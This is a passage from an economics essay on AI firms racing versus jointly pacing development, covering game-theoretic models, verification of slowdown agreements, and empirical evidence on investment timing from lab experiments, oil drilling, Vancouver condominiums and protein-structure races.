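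A firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no disaster. Starting from a tie at the safety level, and measuring in years of current profits,

value of pacing = 1/[r − g(α − β)]

value of racing = 1/[r + λ − (α − β)]

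Pacing is worth more to both firms when its denominator is smaller, which means

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the growth the firms give up by slowing down together. Pacing is an equilibrium above this hazard rate but cannot last below it, because either firm can then secure at least the value of racing by going ahead on its own.

But racing also remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. When firms slow down together, each loses some growth but avoids some of the damage from its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone avoids none of that damage, so it gives up growth at the full rate α. The hazard must therefore be higher for a leader to slow down alone than for the firms to slow down together.

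Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.25, g is 0.6 and the interest rate is 30 per cent. The two cut-offs are then hazard rates of 10 and 20 per cent a year.

| Hazard rate if firms race | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 10.0 | Racing |
| 15% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Both |
| 25% | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing |

At a hazard rate of 15 per cent a year, both firms would be better off pacing but could still be stuck in a race. At 5 per cent they prefer to race, although this would bring a disaster after 20 years on average. The firms count only their own lost profits, so society could want them to slow down at a much lower hazard rate than the one at which they would choose to. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about other people's losses.

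Faster safety research raises the speed at which firms can advance safely, so they give up less by pacing. If g were 0.8, the cut-offs would fall to 5 and 10 per cent.

The choice to pause also depends on how far capabilities are already ahead of safety research. In *Racing to Ruin* the danger ends when development does, but here existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. At a hazard rate of 15 per cent, two equal firms would rather pause than race only if safety research needed no more than about a year to catch up. If it needed longer, a pause would avoid too little of the danger to make up for the lost growth. Firms that wait too long to begin pacing may therefore no longer benefit from it.

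### Progress that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh also allow for models that companies use internally before release. New capabilities then earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival only after a fixed delay, during which a firm can secretly build a lead.

The more the firms gain from pacing, the longer the delay at which it can still be an equilibrium. With the same numbers and a hazard rate of 15 per cent, the delay can be at most about four years. At 11 per cent, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about eight months. At 20 per cent or more, pacing can be an equilibrium whatever the delay, because a firm would not want to race even in secret. Below 10 per cent, openness does not help, since both firms prefer to race.

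A firm may therefore gain by revealing its internal progress, since a rival that can see the firm holding back is more likely to hold back too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organisation METR, could make the disclosure credible.

### Could anyone check a promise to slow down?

The model of pacing is close to the proposal Amodei made in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic.

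To tell a coordination problem from a prisoner's dilemma, we can ask whether a company would slow down if it were sure that its rivals would. A wish for everyone to slow down isn't enough to distinguish them, because both sides of a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all competitors would pause, he answered, "I think so." If he meant it, the companies face a coordination problem, which reliable monitoring could help solve. Amodei said on the same occasion that he would prefer such an outcome, but that an enforceable agreement was "very hard" to get.

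Some of the necessary monitoring exists. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies were using internally. But a voluntary evaluator can report only on companies that give it access, and pacing could fail if one serious competitor did not take part. The computer scientists who asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing presumably consider the existing ones insufficient. Monitoring between countries is harder still. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments before cooperation could work.

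Tan suggests monitoring computing hardware and requiring independent safety audits, but warns that good information could also cause a rush at the end, because a developer that learned its rival was about to deploy AGI might deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize sharing, so that coming second would be less disastrous.

The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* always know what level of capability is safe, but real developers have no agreed way to measure it. Even with perfect access to each other's laboratories, two companies could disagree about whether either had exceeded that level. In the example with a 15 per cent hazard rate, a company that thought safety research was six months behind would want both to pause, while one that thought it was two years behind would want to race.

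## How the predictions compare with what people and firms do

*A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2007) cites surveys in which fewer than 30 per cent of large corporations used real options theory. The theory could still describe what firms do if experienced managers invest at about the right time without doing the mathematics. Economists have tested its predictions in laboratory experiments with students and against records of oil wells, apartment buildings and protein research.

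### Can people learn to wait?

Oprea and colleagues gave 69 students the lone investor's problem. In each of 80 rounds, a student saw a project's cost and watched its value rise and fall on a screen. The student could invest at any time and earn the difference between value and cost, but the project could also vanish at any moment, a risk that took the place of an interest rate. Rounds lasted half a minute or a minute on average.

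The four groups of students faced different combinations of volatility, drift and risk that the project would vanish. The table shows how far above its cost the project's value should have risen before students invested, and how far they actually let it rise.

| Best premium over cost | Average premium, rounds 1–20 | Average premium, rounds 61–80 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 16% | 20% |
| 49% | 26% | 37% |
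| 50% | 31% | 40% |
| 80% | 48% | 80% |

In 56 per cent of rounds, the project vanished before the student invested. Students who waited for a high value lost the project more often, so the averages include a correction for these rounds.

At first, every group of students invested too early, by the widest margin where waiting was most valuable. They became more patient with practice, but the two middle groups still reached only about three-quarters and four-fifths of the best premium. The last group's average premium ended up right, but the standard deviation of its students' individual premiums rose from 21 to 82 percentage points, so the average is poor evidence that each of them had learned when to invest.

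Students also reacted too little to volatility. The increase in volatility between groups should have raised the premium by 32 percentage points, but raised it by only 22. Oprea and colleagues calculate that risk aversion could explain little of the early investment. The published version, *Learning to wait* (2009), reports the same overall pattern.

The students learned from their mistakes, raising their premium after seeing that they had invested too soon and lowering it after losing a profitable project. The developer of a transformative technology gets only one or a few attempts, so the first 20 rounds are probably a better guide to its behaviour than the last 20. Those early rounds suggest that an inexperienced investor may invest too early even without a rival.

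### Preemption among students

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) extended Lambrecht and Perraudin's model of hidden costs to any number of firms and tested it on 72 students in groups of three. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80. The value of the project started at 50, and the first student to invest took the whole profit. Everyone played 10 rounds alone, then 25 against rivals, then 10 more alone.

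A lone investor should wait for a premium of about 50 per cent under the conditions half the students faced, and about 80 per cent under the conditions the other half faced. The model predicts that this difference will matter a great deal to a lone investor but hardly at all to one with rivals, who should invest before reaching either premium. The results matched the prediction. Students playing alone invested at median values of about 80 and 87, while those with rivals invested at about 66 or 67 under both sets of conditions. Practice does not explain why students invested at lower values when they had rivals, because the last 10 rounds they played alone gave results broadly similar to the first 10.

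The student with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time, as the model also predicts. In equilibrium, a student's profit margin should shrink by about 1 point for every 3 points of extra cost, but many students seem to have aimed for a margin of 5 or 6 points whatever their cost. If everyone does that, the student with the lowest cost still invests first. In simulations, using a fixed margin instead of the equilibrium plan cost a player less than one cent a round. When Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to rounds with more money at stake, margins did fall as costs rose, so the evidence that students used a fixed margin is mixed.

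Margins also shrank over the 25 rounds, from about 7 points to 4 in one group and from about 8 to 3 in the other, although the model predicts no change. Rivals became less patient with experience, whereas lone investors became more patient.

The experiment could not test Weeds's prediction that rivals may hold back together. Students could not respond to a rival's investment, because they did not learn of it until the round was over. They also faced newly drawn opponents each round, so they could not build trust.

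### Oil wells and apartment buildings

Field studies test the predictions on firms' investments rather than on students' choices in experiments. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, used oil drilling in Texas to test whether higher volatility delays investment. Expected volatility can be estimated from the prices of options on future oil, which depend on how much traders expect the oil price to move. Kellogg found that drilling responded to expected volatility by about as much as the theory predicts, and that a firm that ignored volatility would lose a significant amount of money.

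Oil prices are often most volatile in a crisis, when credit is scarce and demand is weak, so drilling might fall for those reasons rather than because of uncertainty. But it would be a coincidence if scarce credit and weak demand produced a response of the predicted size. Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, also found that uncertainty reduces drilling. They used weekly data on American oil rigs since 2012, which need weaker assumptions than monthly data to separate the effect of uncertainty from other influences.

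Other evidence helps to distinguish option value from a dislike of risk. *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition* (Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, 2009) cites Moel and Tufano's study of 285 gold mines, which found that a volatile gold price made owners less likely both to close a working mine and to reopen a closed one. Real options theory predicts both delays, as Dixit argued, whereas a mere dislike of risk would have given owners more reason to close. But the paper also cites a study of North Sea oil that found only limited evidence of a link between volatility and investment.

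Their own study of 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998 examines whether competition weakens the effect of volatility. A one-standard-deviation rise in local price volatility cut the chance that a developer would build in a given month by 13 per cent, the same effect as a 9 per cent fall in prices.

Bulan and colleagues then counted the other projects built within a kilometre of each site over the next four years. For a site with the average number, 23, the same rise in volatility reduced the chance of building by 13 per cent. The reduction was 9 per cent for a site with 50 per cent more projects nearby, and there was almost no effect for the most crowded 5 per cent of sites. This supports models in which rivals destroy the value of waiting over Leahy's model, in which competitive firms wait for the same price as a monopolist.

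Many Vancouver developers were small local firms that could not insure against a fall in local prices, so they may have delayed building out of caution. Bulan and colleagues reply that caution alone would not explain why volatility mattered less where there were more rivals. This is a good but incomplete answer, because the data do not show who built each project. If large firms with many projects elsewhere preferred the districts with more rivals, volatility would matter less there even if nobody feared preemption.

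The study also found that, at a given level of prices, developers were more likely to build when they could expect prices to fall quickly, which is a sign of panic. Grenadier had predicted this in 1996, reasoning that each owner of a vacant site would rush to build before a neighbour took the remaining demand.

### What racing does to quality

In Qi's model of AI releases, the threat of preemption makes firms release cruder products. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested the same idea on structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records when teams worked on each protein and how well their model of its shape fits the experimental data. This fit provides a measure of quality that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

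Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would receive. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the structures of the more promising proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of the results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

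Important proteins may be harder to work on, but that does not seem to fully explain why their structures were of lower quality. Adjusting for measures of complexity barely changed the results, though such measures could miss something. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to cover a wide variety of proteins, and who published only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent for other scientists. Quality fell less steeply with importance in these groups, whereas it should have fallen just as steeply if difficulty were the whole explanation. In a survey experiment, researchers in several fields also said they would work faster and make fewer checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

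The prize for coming first need not be overwhelming to have this effect. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. AI developers could likewise cut corners in a market where coming second is still profitable.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Doing the work carefully the first time would have been cheaper, but scientists could correct the mistakes. The loss from a rushed AI release would be similarly correctable only if the developer could withdraw the product before it did serious harm.

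### Why AI companies spend so early

Technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year before anyone knows what AGI would be worth. Preemption could explain this spending, but so could several other motives, so the total alone is not enough to establish preemption.

| Possible reason for early spending | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Preemption | A firm slows down when a rival suffers a long delay |
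| High expected returns | A firm carries on, or spends more to win the delayed rival's customers |
| Cheap capital | Spending falls when funding becomes expensive, especially at firms that rely on outside money |
| Options on later growth | Contracts let firms expand or cancel, and firms buy more such rights when uncertainty rises |
| Inexperience | Managers who have lived through earlier booms and busts commit less |

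A rival's delay is the most useful of these tests because preemption and high expected returns predict different responses to it. But the cause of the delay matters. If a failed training run or a lawsuit holds up one developer, the others learn something about the race while paying the same for chips. If the delayed firm cancels a large chip order, its rivals might spend more simply because chips are easier to get.

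The evidence available in 2026 is mixed. Microsoft's shortage of computing capacity supports the explanation based on returns, at least for data centres that serve today's customers, but its practice of building in stages suggests that it wants to stay flexible. Google's purchase commitments would reduce its flexibility if it cannot cancel them, though they might still be preemptive if they secure scarce equipment before a rival can.

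Investment also depends on the cost and availability of capital. OpenAI relies on outside funding because it spends more than it earns. In Vancouver, a rise of one percentage point in the real interest rate cut the monthly chance of building by 52 per cent, four times the effect of a large rise in volatility. If a study of AI investment left out the cost of funding, investment driven by cheap funding could easily look like a response to fear of rivals.

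Preemption most plausibly explains spending on frontier research, where a firm expects a lasting advantage from being first, and least plausibly explains spending on capacity that customers have already ordered. Company accounts rarely separate these two kinds of spending. Several heads of AI companies have supported a joint slowdown, as one would expect if they felt trapped in a race, but expressing support requires little of them.

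The timing of releases is just as ambiguous. AI developers release similar models within months of one another, which might be because they fear preemption, but might also be because they receive the same new chips at the same time or read the same research. A better test would follow Hill and Stein and measure how long each developer spends checking a finished model. If that time shrinks when a rival's release is imminent, and shrinks less for models that face no close competitor, preemption is the most likely reason.

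Companies that use AI seem to have behaved differently from those that build it. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, which found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the option to wait. The contrast with AI developers fits the theory, since an ordinary firm deciding whether to replace its equipment has less to fear from a rival's head start. But the exposed firms may also have expected AI to reduce their profits or their need for office space, and either would lower investment even if waiting had no value. If the option to wait is the reason, these firms should have cut irreversible purchases more than reversible ones, and their investment should recover as the effects of AI become clearer.

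Rivals can also affect a firm's timing by revealing information. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* argues that researchers can rarely separate this effect from other strategic motives, such as the advantage of moving first. The paper avoids the problem by studying extra oil wells on land where a firm already has the drilling rights and an initial well. A neighbour's drilling gives the firm information about the rock without taking anything from it. AI has no such clean case, because a competitor's new model both shows what is possible and takes customers. Azevedo and Paxson described the empirical research on option games as limited even for ordinary industries.

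### How far the trigger moves

Even if economists knew why firms were investing, they would still need to measure uncertainty and the value of coming first to judge whether the firms were investing too soon. Kellogg could take expected volatility from the prices of oil options, and Hill and Stein could estimate the value of coming first from many past races, but nobody can do either for a technology that will arrive only once.

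Suppose that AGI would cost a developer $100 billion and that a disaster would cost it another $1 trillion. The interest rate is 4 per cent and the drift is zero. The developer also faces a fixed hazard rate of losing the whole prize to a rival, which it adds to the interest rate, as McDonald and Siegel's lone investor would. If AGI is safe with probability π, the developer should invest when a safe AGI would be worth

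β/(β − 1) × [100 + (1 − π) × 1,000]/π

in billions of dollars. The table gives this trigger for values of each input that informed people might defend.

| Volatility | Hazard rate of losing to a rival, per year | Trigger if the chance of disaster is 1% | Trigger if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 177 | 355 |
| 20% | 50% | 135 | 269 |
| 50% | 5% | 340 | 681 |
| 50% | 50% | 179 | 358 |

The highest trigger is five times the lowest. A developer that valued a safe AGI at $300 billion should invest in four of the eight cases and wait in the rest. The true range is wider, because the calculation holds the cost of a disaster fixed and ignores that the rival might speed up in response. It also assumes that the loser gets nothing. If second place were worth something, the developer would lose less if a rival won, which would raise the trigger much as a lower hazard rate would.

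Raising the chance of disaster from 1 to 10 per cent doubles the trigger in every row, a larger effect than either of the other inputs has here. If a disaster would cost the developer $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the same increase would multiply the trigger by six. This input is also the hardest to estimate from past data, because nobody can count how often AGI causes disasters before any AGI exists.
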